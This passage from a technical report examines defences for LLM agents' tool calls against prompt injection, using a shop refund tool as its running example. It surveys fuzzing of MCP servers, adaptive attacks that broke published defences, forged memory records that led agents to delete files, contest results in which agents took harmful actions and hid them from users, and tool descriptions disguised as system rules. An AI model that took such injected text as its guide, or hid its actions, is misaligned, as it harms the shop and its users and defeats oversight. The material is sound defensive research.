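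The best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's engines generally had the lowest empirical coverage, but they complied very reliably with the schemas they accepted. Rejecting a schema is safer than failing to enforce it, since a developer notices the rejection before release. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas that XGrammar, an open-source engine, failed to enforce, accepting complete texts that broke them. One required an object with named fields, but XGrammar accepted the number 0. The audit searched for counterexamples, so it gives no error rate for schemas in general.

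*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that structured-output features vary by vendor and version in how strictly they enforce a schema. A team that relies on one of these features would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed provider.

Even a perfect engine can enforce only what a grammar can express. Many engines translate the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building text from smaller parts. Such a grammar can't in general require two values to be equal, as *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) explains. It also has no access to the shop's database, so it can't require a refund to match the price the customer paid.

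A schema also influences which of the permitted values the model chooses. The model writes each field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the text it uses to compute the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* therefore treats the wording of field names as a channel for instructions. A schema or tool description that an outsider supplies is untrusted input, as the schema attacks in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) show.

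### From 500 million valid refunds to two

A four-digit order number has 10,000 possible values. Amounts from £0.01 to £500.00, in whole pence, have 50,000. The schema for the refund tool therefore permits

10,000 × 50,000 = 500,000,000

different calls, and a compromised model can make any of them.

Suppose customers must sign in to file a ticket, and this customer has two orders. The shop's code can look up these orders before the model runs and offer the model only those two. If the shop refunds only the full price, the code can also take the amount from the order record, so the model doesn't supply one. The model can then make one of two refund calls, or none, so an attacker who controls its choice controls at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, down from about 28.9 bits.

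The code could write the two order numbers into the schema as the only permitted values. It could also keep one fixed schema with the options 1 and 2, and translate the answer into an order number afterwards. Anthropic compiles each new schema before its first use and stores schemas for up to 24 hours, so a fixed schema needs compiling only once and keeps order numbers out of the store.

Either of the two remaining refunds may be wrong. The parcel may have arrived on time, or the shop may have already refunded the order. The customer may have complained about one order while the model chose the other. The shop needs a rule that checks the delivery date and payment history in its own records. That rule may leave one permitted refund or none. If it leaves one, the model decides only whether to propose it.

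Partial refunds widen the choice again. If the two orders cost £30 and £45 and the model may name any amount up to the price, there are 3,000 + 4,500 = 7,500 valid calls. They also allow an attacker to repeat a small refund. A rule that compares each amount with the price would permit two refunds of £20 on the £30 order, for a total of £40. The monitor has to remember earlier refunds and require

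a + R ≤ P

where a is the proposed amount, R the total already refunded on the order and P the price paid. After the first £20, R is 20, and a second £20 would bring the total to £40, so the monitor refuses it. A schema can't express this rule because it describes one call at a time and keeps no record.

A limit on total refunds per order doesn't restrict small refunds spread over many orders. A shop that worries about those needs further limits, such as one on each customer's total and one on the agent's daily total. The agent's daily limit applies even if one person opens several accounts.

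### Form, meaning and authorisation

The refund example involves three different questions about a call, and a schema can answer only one of them.

| | Question | At the shop | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Does the call have the right fields, types and ranges? | The order number has four digits and the amount is a number | The schema |
| Meaning | Do the values refer to the right things? | The number identifies the order the customer complained about, and the amount is in pounds | The order database, the customer or an employee |
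| Authorisation | May this person have this effect now? | The order belongs to this customer, arrived late and still qualifies for a refund | The login, the policy and the record of past refunds |

Tests outside security show that output can fit a schema and still be wrong. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) asked models to design electronic circuits as structured data. Only three of GPT-4o-mini's designs, or 2%, broke the schema. Constrained decoding can't rule out faults such as a missing ground connection or a short-circuited power source, because these depend on how the parts connect. In one of the three failures, the model replied in conversational Spanish. Forcing that reply into the right format would not necessarily have produced the circuit the user wanted.

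Tool calls have the same problem. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes calls from a standard benchmark that fitted the schema but had the wrong value, such as a location that didn't match the reference answer. The schema allowed several values, and the model output a wrong one.

An attacker widens the gap between a call's form and its authorisation. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) report tests in which an attacker's text dictated a complete tool call, including the arguments, in six widely used agent frameworks. They conclude that a tool has to treat every argument as untrusted, even when the call fits its schema. However, *MCPGuard* (2025) reports that tool servers typically pass the arguments a model writes straight to the underlying software. It treats authorisation as a separate control,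 which the operator of a remote server has to configure.

Identity belongs under authorisation, so the model shouldn't fill it in. If the refund tool had a field for the customer number, the model would take the value from the conversation or the ticket, which a stranger may have written. A check that the order belongs to the customer would then compare two values from the same untrusted source. An attacker could pass it by supplying another customer's order number and customer number.

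The shop's code should instead take the customer number from the login and add it after the model writes the call. The same applies to other values that carry authority, such as an employee's role, a note that somebody approved the refund, or the account that receives the money.

The tool should also refuse fields that its schema doesn't list. Otherwise a call could include an extra customer number, which might overwrite the real one when code merges the call with data from the login. When developers turn on strict enforcement, Anthropic and OpenAI both require schemas to forbid unlisted fields. An application that also accepts calls by other routes needs its own check.

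### Classes of boundary-case input

Even a correct rule can fail if the check and the tool interpret the same call differently. Boundary-case inputs exploit such differences.

| Class | Example | How the check and the tool can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and types | An amount of "100", written as text | The check compares texts in alphabetical order, in which "100" comes before "50", while the tool pays £100 |
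| Length | A reply longer than the tool can send | The check reads all of it, but the customer receives only the first part |
| Missing or duplicate fields | A call with no amount, or with two | The check reads a missing amount as zero and the tool as a full refund, or the check reads the first amount and the tool the second |
| Encodings | A Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one | An employee recognises a familiar name, while the software looks up a different one |
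| Equivalent paths and addresses | Two ways of writing the location of one file | The check blocks one of them, while the tool accepts both |
| Lists in place of single values | Two email addresses in the recipient field | The check finds an approved address, and the tool sends to both |

A boundary case such as a negative refund can defeat a rule that tracks past refunds. Suppose the monitor records a refund of −£50 on the £30 order before the payment service rejects it. The recorded total is then −£50, so the rule a + R ≤ P would permit a refund of £80. The monitor should refuse amounts below one penny and correct its record when a payment fails.

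Some JSON parsers also accept NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every greater-than or less-than comparison is false. A check that rejects amounts above £500 would therefore let NaN through, while one that allows only amounts from £0.01 to £500 would reject it. Default-deny rules like the second are safer here too, because they reject unforeseen values.

A schema catches some of these inputs. It can require a number instead of text, or a single value instead of a list. But two email addresses separated by a comma are still a single piece of text, so the schema can only reject them if it also requires the format of one address. A validator may also miss a duplicate field. The JSON standard only recommends that field names be unique, and before the validator runs, many parsers keep only the last value without reporting an error. Constrained decoding should prevent duplicates when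 it writes the fields in a fixed order, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Schemas are weakest with paths and addresses, because a path to a private file and a path to a public one are both text. The tool itself has to restrict which paths and addresses it accepts, and programmers can forget to check some arguments. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that this happened in Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git.

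### One standard form for the check and the tool

The monitor argument assumes that the call the monitor approves is the call that runs. The following steps make that true.

1. Parse the text of the call once, with a parser that refuses duplicate fields and special values such as NaN.
2. Convert every value to one standard form, such as whole pence for money and a full path for a file.
3. Check the converted values against the schema and the policy.
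4. Pass the same converted object to the tool, rather than the original text.
5. Refuse the call if any step fails.

The monitor parses and converts the text of a call, then checks the result. If the tool receives the original text and interprets it with its own code, the check is valid only if both interpretations agree for every text an attacker could produce, which nobody can test. Passing the tool the object that the monitor checked removes the need for this test, provided that nothing later converts the values again. A second round of decoding could turn a harmless file name into a different one.

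In their tests, Ananto and colleagues check file paths with a method that would also work in a monitor. They convert the requested path and the permitted folder to absolute paths, and resolve references to parent folders and symbolic links (entries that point to another location). They then check whether the resulting path is inside the folder, so the way an attacker writes the path doesn't affect the result.

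A converted path can still become outdated if someone replaces the file with a link after the check but before the tool uses it. The monitor can avoid this by opening the file itself, checking it, and passing the open file to the tool. An open file both names a resource and grants access to it, as in Hardy's remedy for the compiler. Looking up the same web address a second time can also lead to a different computer, so the code should connect to the numeric address it checked.

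The standard form has to follow the tool's own rules. Converting file names to lower case would be a mistake on a system that treats "Report" and "report" as different, because the check would then examine the wrong file.

The last step also applies to incomplete calls. Some applications try to repair a cut-off call by adding the missing brackets, but the last value may be incomplete too, so a refund of £450 could become £45, or an order number could lose a digit. OpenAI lets applications process arguments while the model is still writing them. That is useful for showing progress, but the monitor should wait until the call is complete before deciding.

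### What fuzzing studies have found

Software testers look for boundary cases by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. According to *Language-Based Protocol Testing*, Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, has helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects.

Conventional fuzzers mainly detect crashes, so they can miss an agent tool that reads a private file and returns normally. Fuzzing agent tools therefore requires a different oracle, which is the method a fuzzer uses to recognise a failure. Ananto and colleagues derive their oracles from the descriptions that tools give the model. If a description promises a file "within the workspace", any access outside the workspace counts as a failure.

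1. A language model reads the description and selects suitable checks from a collection of 74, about three on average.
2. The model writes about 11 starting inputs that fit the tool's schema and suit those checks.
3. The fuzzer varies the inputs for 60 seconds and favours variations that reach new parts of the code.
4. Fixed code decides whether a call was a failure. In Python tools it can observe which files, programs and network addresses the call reaches. In other tools it mainly looks for hostile inputs that the tool accepted.

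They applied this to MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. They narrowed 13,875 public records to 273 servers on which at least one call succeeded. The fuzzer reported 508 possible bugs. After reproducing the reports by hand, they rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers, or 43% of the servers tested.

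| Type of bug | Number | What the input can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text without making it harmless |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | False entries appear in the tool's log |
| Request forgery | 7 | The server contacts an address it shouldn't |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Data leaves the system |
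| Command injection | 3 | The tool runs a command hidden in an argument |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | A file remains after the call |

About two-thirds of the bugs involve reflected output or log entries, and the harm they do depends on who reads the text and what they do with it. The path traversal bugs are more relevant to a designer because they break a written limit on what the tool can reach. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' computer.

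In one experiment, Ananto and colleagues removed the step that uses the descriptions to select checks, and reports of path traversal fell from about 100 to zero. The schema lists a path, a web address and a database query only as text, so without that step the fuzzer could not select which rule to test.

Other studies test different parts of the problem.

- *ChainFuzzer* (2026) looks for sequences of tools that end in a high-impact operation, then searches for prompts that make an agent run them. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agents, and about 83% of them needed more than one tool.
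- *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 of 640 servers that anyone could reach over the internet. Of the vulnerabilities it found, 68 received entries in GitHub's public register. The study tested live servers because source code alone can't show how an operator has configured access.
- ToolFuzz tests whether a tool's documentation lets an agent use it correctly. As *PALADIN* (2025) reports, its tests of 32 tools from the LangChain framework and 35 custom tools exposed over 20 times as many documentation failures as simpler methods based on prompts. It measures reliability more than security, though an agent that misunderstands a tool can also do harm.

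The ChainFuzzer result shows that testing each tool separately would miss many problems, though it doesn't mean that 83% of all vulnerabilities involve several tools, because the program searches for sequences. Ananto and colleagues acknowledge that their fuzzer makes single calls and doesn't cover behaviour that depends on earlier ones. A fuzzer of that kind would never discover that the shop's policy permits repeated small refunds.

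### What testing cannot show

A clean result may mean only that the fuzzer never reached the relevant code. The 273 servers contained 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 of them ran in each of three repeated campaigns. Many of the others needed a password or an outside service. On one server with 123 tools, only one call succeeded because the rest failed at login. A refund tool that needs access to a payment service would probably go untested unless its developer set up a test account.

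Results also vary from run to run. The three campaigns turned up 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. Longer runs on 34 of the servers found 22 confirmed bugs that the one-minute runs had missed, some of them after more than an hour. Other tools, including code scanners and a language model that reviewed the source, flagged 88 servers where the fuzzer had no confirmed bugs. Ananto and colleagues didn't verify most of those warnings, so the number of missed bugs is unknown.

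Testers also have to decide what counts as a bug. The rival system VIPER-MCP reported successful exploits on four servers where the fuzzer found nothing, and in each case the tool's purpose was to run code supplied by the caller. Ananto and colleagues reasonably don't call this a bug, since the tool works as described. Such a tool would still be a serious danger to the shop, because a compromised model could use it to run any program. Testing the tool against its description can't show whether the shop's agent should have access to it.

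The number of permitted calls also limits what tests can establish. At the fuzzer's rate of about 45 calls per second, trying all 500 million valid refunds once would take about 129 days, and the result would apply to only one state of the order records. Fuzzers save time by concentrating on unusual values, but they leave most calls untried. In the version with two possible refunds, each order has eight possible states if the shop's rule depends only on whether the order arrived late, whether the shop has already refunded it and whether the deadline has passed. The developer can then test the rule on all 16 combinations of order and state, which comes close to the complete testing that Anderson required of a reference monitor.

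## Experiments on defences that rely on the model to resist

The result of an experiment on a model's resistance depends on which attacks the testers try and how long they keep trying, because nobody can test a model on every ticket a stranger might write. The shop's refund rule is easier to test because the shop can check all 16 combinations of order and state.

Developers have five main ways to make a model resist. The simplest is a hardened prompt, which adds warnings or repeats instructions. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is more likely to follow it. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data.

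Two other methods change the model itself. Developers can train it on examples of attacks, hoping it will also resist attacks it hasn't seen. They can also train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and retrieved data comes last.

The fifth method adds a detector, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Some detectors instead give a model a dummy task along with the suspicious text, and raise an alarm if the text diverts the model from the task.

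### How well models separate instructions from data

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how often models act on harmless requests in text that they should only process. In one test, the model has to say whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative. The passage also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If the answer includes the word "murder", the model has followed the request instead of analysing it as part of the passage.

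Each of the 9,160 tests runs twice, once with the extra question among the instructions and once in the data. Two scores follow:

separation = (questions answered only when among the instructions) / (questions answered when among the instructions)

utility = (questions answered when among the instructions) / (all questions)

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions when they are among the instructions, and also answers 200 of those 800 when they are in the data. Its separation is 600/800, or 75%, and its utility is 800/1,000, or 80%.

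With no special measures, the nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on separation. The averages for the seven open models show the effects of three remedies.

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several hand-written prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by automatic optimisation | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 95.5% | 50.0% |

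Fine-tuning nearly solved the problem of separating instructions from data, but the fine-tuned models often failed to answer questions they should have answered. GPT-4 did best with a hand-written prompt, which raised its separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. Even so, it answered roughly 400 questions in the data, none of them written by an attacker. GPT-4 also helped generate the test set, which may have given it an advantage.

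These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The measure can also make a model appear secure because it is incapable, a weakness that affects later tests. Smaller models often separated better than larger ones from the same family, and Zverev and colleagues suspect this is because small models struggle to do two tasks at once.

Ordinarily a word has the same vector in trusted and untrusted text, and Pant and colleagues' argument about inseparability starts from this fact. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, rotates the vector of every data token by a fixed quarter turn, so the model can distinguish data from instructions at the first layer. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, separation was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in standard models. The average success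 rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another.

The software has to know which text is data, which is easy when tickets arrive through a web form. But the rotation only labels the text, and the model still has to learn in training what the label means. The attacks that still succeed show that it learns this imperfectly.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

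Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, carried out the attacks on twelve published defences that Willison summarised. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They distinguish three levels of access:

- full access to the model's parameters and internal calculations;
- access to its output and the probabilities it gives to each possible token;
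- access to its output only.

In all their attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts and uses them to improve the next proposal. Four kinds of search work this way.

1. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. The researchers found them unreliable for text.
2. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, which receives a higher reward the closer it gets to its goal.
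3. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attempts and has a language model write variations on the best ones. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
4. Human attackers revise their own attempts. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and could watch the agent's tool calls as it responded.

The automated attacks raised the success rates, most of them originally near zero, to the following levels.

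| Kind of defence | Defence | Test | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Spotlighting | Agent tasks | Above 95% |
| Prompt | Prompt sandwiching | Agent tasks | Above 95% |
| Prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Making the model output a set phrase | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Agent tasks | 96% |
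| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Agent tasks | 90% or more |
| Detector | PIGuard | Agent tasks | 71% |
| Trap | Data Sentinel | Replacing one task with another | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Trap | MELON | Agent tasks | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because they followed each defence's original test and chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against it. A jailbreak defence that failed every time is therefore not necessarily worse than a detector that failed 71% of the time on agent tasks.

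Comparisons within the agent tasks are more reliable. The next table gives the success rate of a fixed attack from the AgentDojo benchmark, followed by the rate for evolutionary search.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 21%, then 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, then 75% | 0%, then 47% | 0%, then 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, then 100% | 28%, then 99% | 25%, then 100% |
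| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, then 96% | 1%, then 99% | 4%, then 99% |

Against MetaSecAlign with spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time and the adaptive attack 99%, so testing with the fixed attack alone would have made the defence look far stronger than it was. Spotlighting also barely slowed the search. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 14 with spotlighting.

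GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the headline figure of above 95%. Spotlighting seems to have given it some protection, since the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break it too, but they haven't shown this. Each figure comes from 80 scenarios and essentially one search per scenario, so small differences mean little.

Protect AI and PIGuard also raised frequent false alarms, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% without a defence to 39% with either detector. PIGuard blocked more attacks than the other detectors, but this may be partly because it blocked so much legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

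People were better attackers than the evolutionary search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual succeeded in 75%. Most single submissions still failed, and fewer than 1% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting. The success rate per submission can therefore be very low even when the success rate per scenario is 100%.

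An attacker who files tickets at the shop would get less feedback than these participants, since they would see only the agent's replies, and this would slow their search for a working attack. But if the attacker can find out which model the shop uses, they could rehearse on a private copy of the agent and see every tool call. The study also left out agents that settle on a plan before reading outside text, as CaMeL does, because most of the attacks would have been certain to fail against them.

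### Whether the model knows where text came from

One possible reason for these failures is that models can't identify who wrote each part of their input. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) investigates this. Leong, an independent researcher, released the study in August, then corrected it heavily in October and told readers not to cite the original headline results.

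Leong trained probes, simple classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In four open-weight models, the probes identified whether text carried the markers of the system prompt, the user, a retrieved document or the agent's memory. Their accuracy was 97.5–100%, compared with 25% for guessing.

This doesn't mean that the models understand who is speaking. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance. In a stricter test that varied source and wording separately, the probes distinguished two wordings from the same source as easily as two different sources, so they may have been detecting formatting and phrasing. In 1,895 trials, changing the activations along the direction the probes had found made no difference to whether the model mentioned the tool.

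The behavioural tests use an agent that manages files. An attacker has put a forged record containing a deletion request in the agent's memory. In the main tests, another record contains an instruction to preserve the files. Leong tried 50 wordings of the forged record on 29 models and obtained three different failure rates from the same 14,294 trials.

| What counts as a failure | Average rate |
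|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected folder | 1.21% |
| A delete call that would cover the protected folder, for example by naming the folder above it | 12.9% |
| Any delete call | 20.2% |

Leong chose the first rule before collecting the data and the second afterwards, which normally makes a result less trustworthy. But the second rule is closer to what a designer needs to know, because deleting a folder would ordinarily delete everything inside it. The first rule has the same flaw as a path check that blocks one way of naming a file and allows another.

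The rate also depended on details that have nothing to do with the attacker.

- The arrangement of the messages mattered, but not in a consistent direction. In one set of tests, GPT-4.1-mini made the forbidden call in 28.8% of trials when the forged record came last, as a tool result, and in 5.2% under an arrangement that ended with a user message. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the rate rose from 19.2% to 54.8%.
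- The same model name could give different results. GPT-4.1 made the call in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another.
- An instruction to examine the record first could help or fail completely. With one version of this instruction, GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 6 of 150 trials. With a longer one that ended by telling it to proceed with the request, it deleted them in all 150.

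Rewording the attack also made a large difference. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a record full of urgent claims to authority, but it obeyed a calm request without them 84% of the time. It had apparently learned to refuse a style of writing. If a shop tests a defence only on alarming messages, the defence could still fail on a polite ticket.

Leong's corrected study also weakens the common idea in this field that models often recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. Ying and colleagues had reported something similar. In a new run of Leong's experiment, models deleted files in 509 of the 3,000 trials in which they had to examine a forged record first. Two other models, used as judges, both classified the response as also expressing doubt about the record in only 25 of those 509 trials. The first version of the study had appeared to show that GPT-4.1-mini detected the forgery and still deleted the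 files in nearly every trial, but its keyword count had mostly picked up sentences stating that there was no sign of a forgery.

The study has serious limits. The tasks are harmless stand-ins in which a simulated tool reports a deletion but deletes nothing, so the rates may not apply to requests that a model has learned to refuse as harmful. In many tests the system prompt doesn't forbid deletion, so obeying a polite request isn't clearly a mistake. Leong reached the commercial models through an institutional gateway and can't confirm which versions responded. No person checked the judges' verdicts, and the data and code aren't public.

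These limits make the individual percentages unreliable as estimates for other agents. The finding that the rate changes with the configuration is less affected, since Leong compared configurations within the same study.

### Red-teaming rates for frontier models

The contest cited in OpenClaw's threat model tested leading models against human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Participants attacked agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. They saw the whole conversation and knew which harmful call the agent had to make, but they could insert text in only one place and had a single turn to succeed.

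Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Both models are now out of date.

These rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action, because an attempt usually counted as successful only if the agent also hid the action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid it in only about a quarter of the cases where it acted, so its rate of harmful actions was probably closer to 2% than 0.5%. Concealment matters to a user who might otherwise notice and object, but the shop loses the money from a wrongful refund either way, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

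The average also hides large differences between scenarios. People broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A shop's risk would be higher or lower than 0.5% depending on whether its task resembled one of the 13. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Attacks that succeeded against one model often worked against others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and found that the 44 that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one strong model and use it against many agents.

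Attackers in the test could see the whole conversation, which real attackers rarely can, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the attackers varied widely in skill and could not continue an attack over several turns, which made the test easier for the models than ordinary use would be. Most models ran with their reasoning mode off. Kimi K2, the only model tested both ways, resisted slightly better with it on.

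Later results show how much the choice of test matters. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for attacking agents in simulated environments, includes a set of tests on legal filings and other legal work. Indirect injections succeeded as follows:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65–66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58–59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10–13% |

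When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This drop may overstate the progress, because participants had written the attacks for earlier models and nobody adapted them to the new one. In the legal tests, Gemini 3 Pro failed more than half the time.

A low attack rate can also have causes other than resistance. OSS-120B, an open model, did better than the GPT models in the legal tests, at 31%, because it can process less text and sometimes missed the injected instruction. Leong found that under one arrangement of messages, Gemini 3 Flash never deleted anything, even in 50 trials where the deletion was authorised, so its attack rate of zero is not evidence of security. A test should always include legitimate requests for the same action, so that testers can tell an agent that resists attacks from one that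 doesn't work.

The contest's organisers now repeat it with new scenarios. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, they held further rounds between April and August 2026, and a separate bounty programme now invites attacks on agents as companies deploy them. The programme's tests are closer to an agent's real conditions than attacks on a model in a simulated conversation.

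### How much a low rate is worth

The differences between models are large enough to affect which one a shop should buy. If 1,000 tickets contained attacks as good as the average contest entry, a model that failed 0.5% of the time would issue about 5 wrongful refunds, and one that failed 8.5% of the time would issue about 85. With a £50 limit per refund, the losses would be at most about £250 and £4,250. The comparison is fair if the same people attacked both models under the same rules, which was roughly true in the contest.

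Resistance also helps where the shop has no rule to enforce, as with the wording of replies that nobody reviews.

It is much harder to justify treating a low attack success rate as a boundary, meaning a limit on what an attacker can achieve. Even a 0.5% rate per attempt would give about a 39% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. The published rates also depend on the attacks and configurations tested. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly found better attacks, and the shop's own prompt, message format and tools will differ from those in any published test. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in an experiment doesn't prove that it is robust.

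The 95% rate from Nasr and colleagues may no longer apply, because training has improved and most of the defences they broke were small additions to models that are now obsolete. Even so, the claim that a model's resistance is a boundary needs evidence that attackers can't also adapt to the new models. Leong's adaptive search made 900 attempts on the newer Claude Sonnet 5 without success, but it was automated and used a much weaker model to write the attacks.

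If the shop does rely on the model to resist attacks on its replies, it needs to measure how often such attacks succeed against its own agent. The testers should know the defence, revise their attacks after each failure and count every harmful reply, whether or not the agent reports it. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the shop changed its prompt or model, and periodically even if it changed neither, because the provider may have replaced the model without changing its name.

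## Experiments on defences that check each tool call

When software checks an agent's tool calls, an attack succeeds only if the model proposes the attacker's call and the check allows it. The success rate is therefore a product:

success rate = (share of attacks in which the model proposes the call) × (share of those calls that the check allows)

A low attack success rate can mean that the model rarely followed the attacker's instructions or that the check blocked the resulting calls. If the model ignored every attack in a test, the rate would be 0% even if the check allowed every call. A designer who assumes the model is compromised needs to know how often the check lets harmful calls through, but most experiments report only the combined rate.

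### What AgentDojo measures

Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a simulated environment from 2024 in which an agent handles office work, a Slack workspace, travel bookings and a bank account. Testers pair each user task with every attacker goal from the same setting, which gives 629 security cases.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
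| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The attacker's text is in data the agent reads during the task. Afterwards, software checks the state of the simulated environment, so no model has to judge the outcome. Testers measure the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

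The mix of cases favours coarse checks. Li and colleagues compared the calls needed for each user task with those needed for each attack. In 524 cases (83%), the attack requires a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a perfect list of permitted tools would stop it without checking any arguments. Only 85 cases reuse the expected tools with changed arguments, such as a different bank account. Nearly half of those are in the banking setting, which is the closest to the shop's refunds.

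The attack texts come from a few fixed templates, so a good score says little about an attacker who knows the defence.

### CaMeL's scores and later reruns

CaMeL, which fixes its plan before the agent reads outside text, has the best-known result on AgentDojo. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the security company LaunchSafe, also reports that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded and that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens. The preprint describes the 77% as completion under attack, whereas Aljumaily and colleagues quote it without mentioning attacks, so the seven-point gap may not show how much CaMeL lowers completion on ordinary tasks.

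Two groups later reran CaMeL to compare it with their own systems. Li and colleagues compared it with ToolFence, and Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared it with VIGIL in the paper of the same name. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the agent used Qwen3-max.

| Where the attack text sits | Tested by | No defence | CaMeL | The group's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data the agent reads (AgentDojo) | Li and colleagues | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
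| Data and stored memory (ASB) | Li and colleagues | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| Tool descriptions (MCPTox) | Li and colleagues | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Several records over a long task (AgentLAB) | Li and colleagues | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |
| Data the agent reads (adapted from AgentDojo) | Lin and colleagues | 38.9% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Tool descriptions, results and error messages (SIREN) | Lin and colleagues | 73.8% | 25.3% | 8.1% |

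Both groups found no successful attacks on CaMeL when the attacker could write only in ordinary data, the case its guarantee covers. CaMeL did much worse when the attacker supplied the tools. In tests by Lin and colleagues, attacks using tool descriptions disguised as binding system rules succeeded 45% of the time. The planning model must read these descriptions to know which tools it can use, so the attacker's text reaches it before the plan is complete. An organisation installing a third-party tool would need someone to review and fix its description first.

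All these reruns used attacks prepared in advance. An automated attacker had refined the AgentLAB texts against another model, but nobody then adapted them to CaMeL. CaMeL can still be vulnerable to attackers who study it. Narisetty and colleagues report that its developers demonstrated two ways to leak information from it, one of them through a program error that the attacker triggers.

### Attackers who adapt to the check

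Narisetty and colleagues did adapt an attack, but to a different system, Progent, which checks every call against rules about tools and arguments. Fixed code does this check, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can widen them after seeing what the tools returned. The researchers targeted that model with an injection that presented the harmful call as a routine step with prior approval, hoping the model would add it to the rules.

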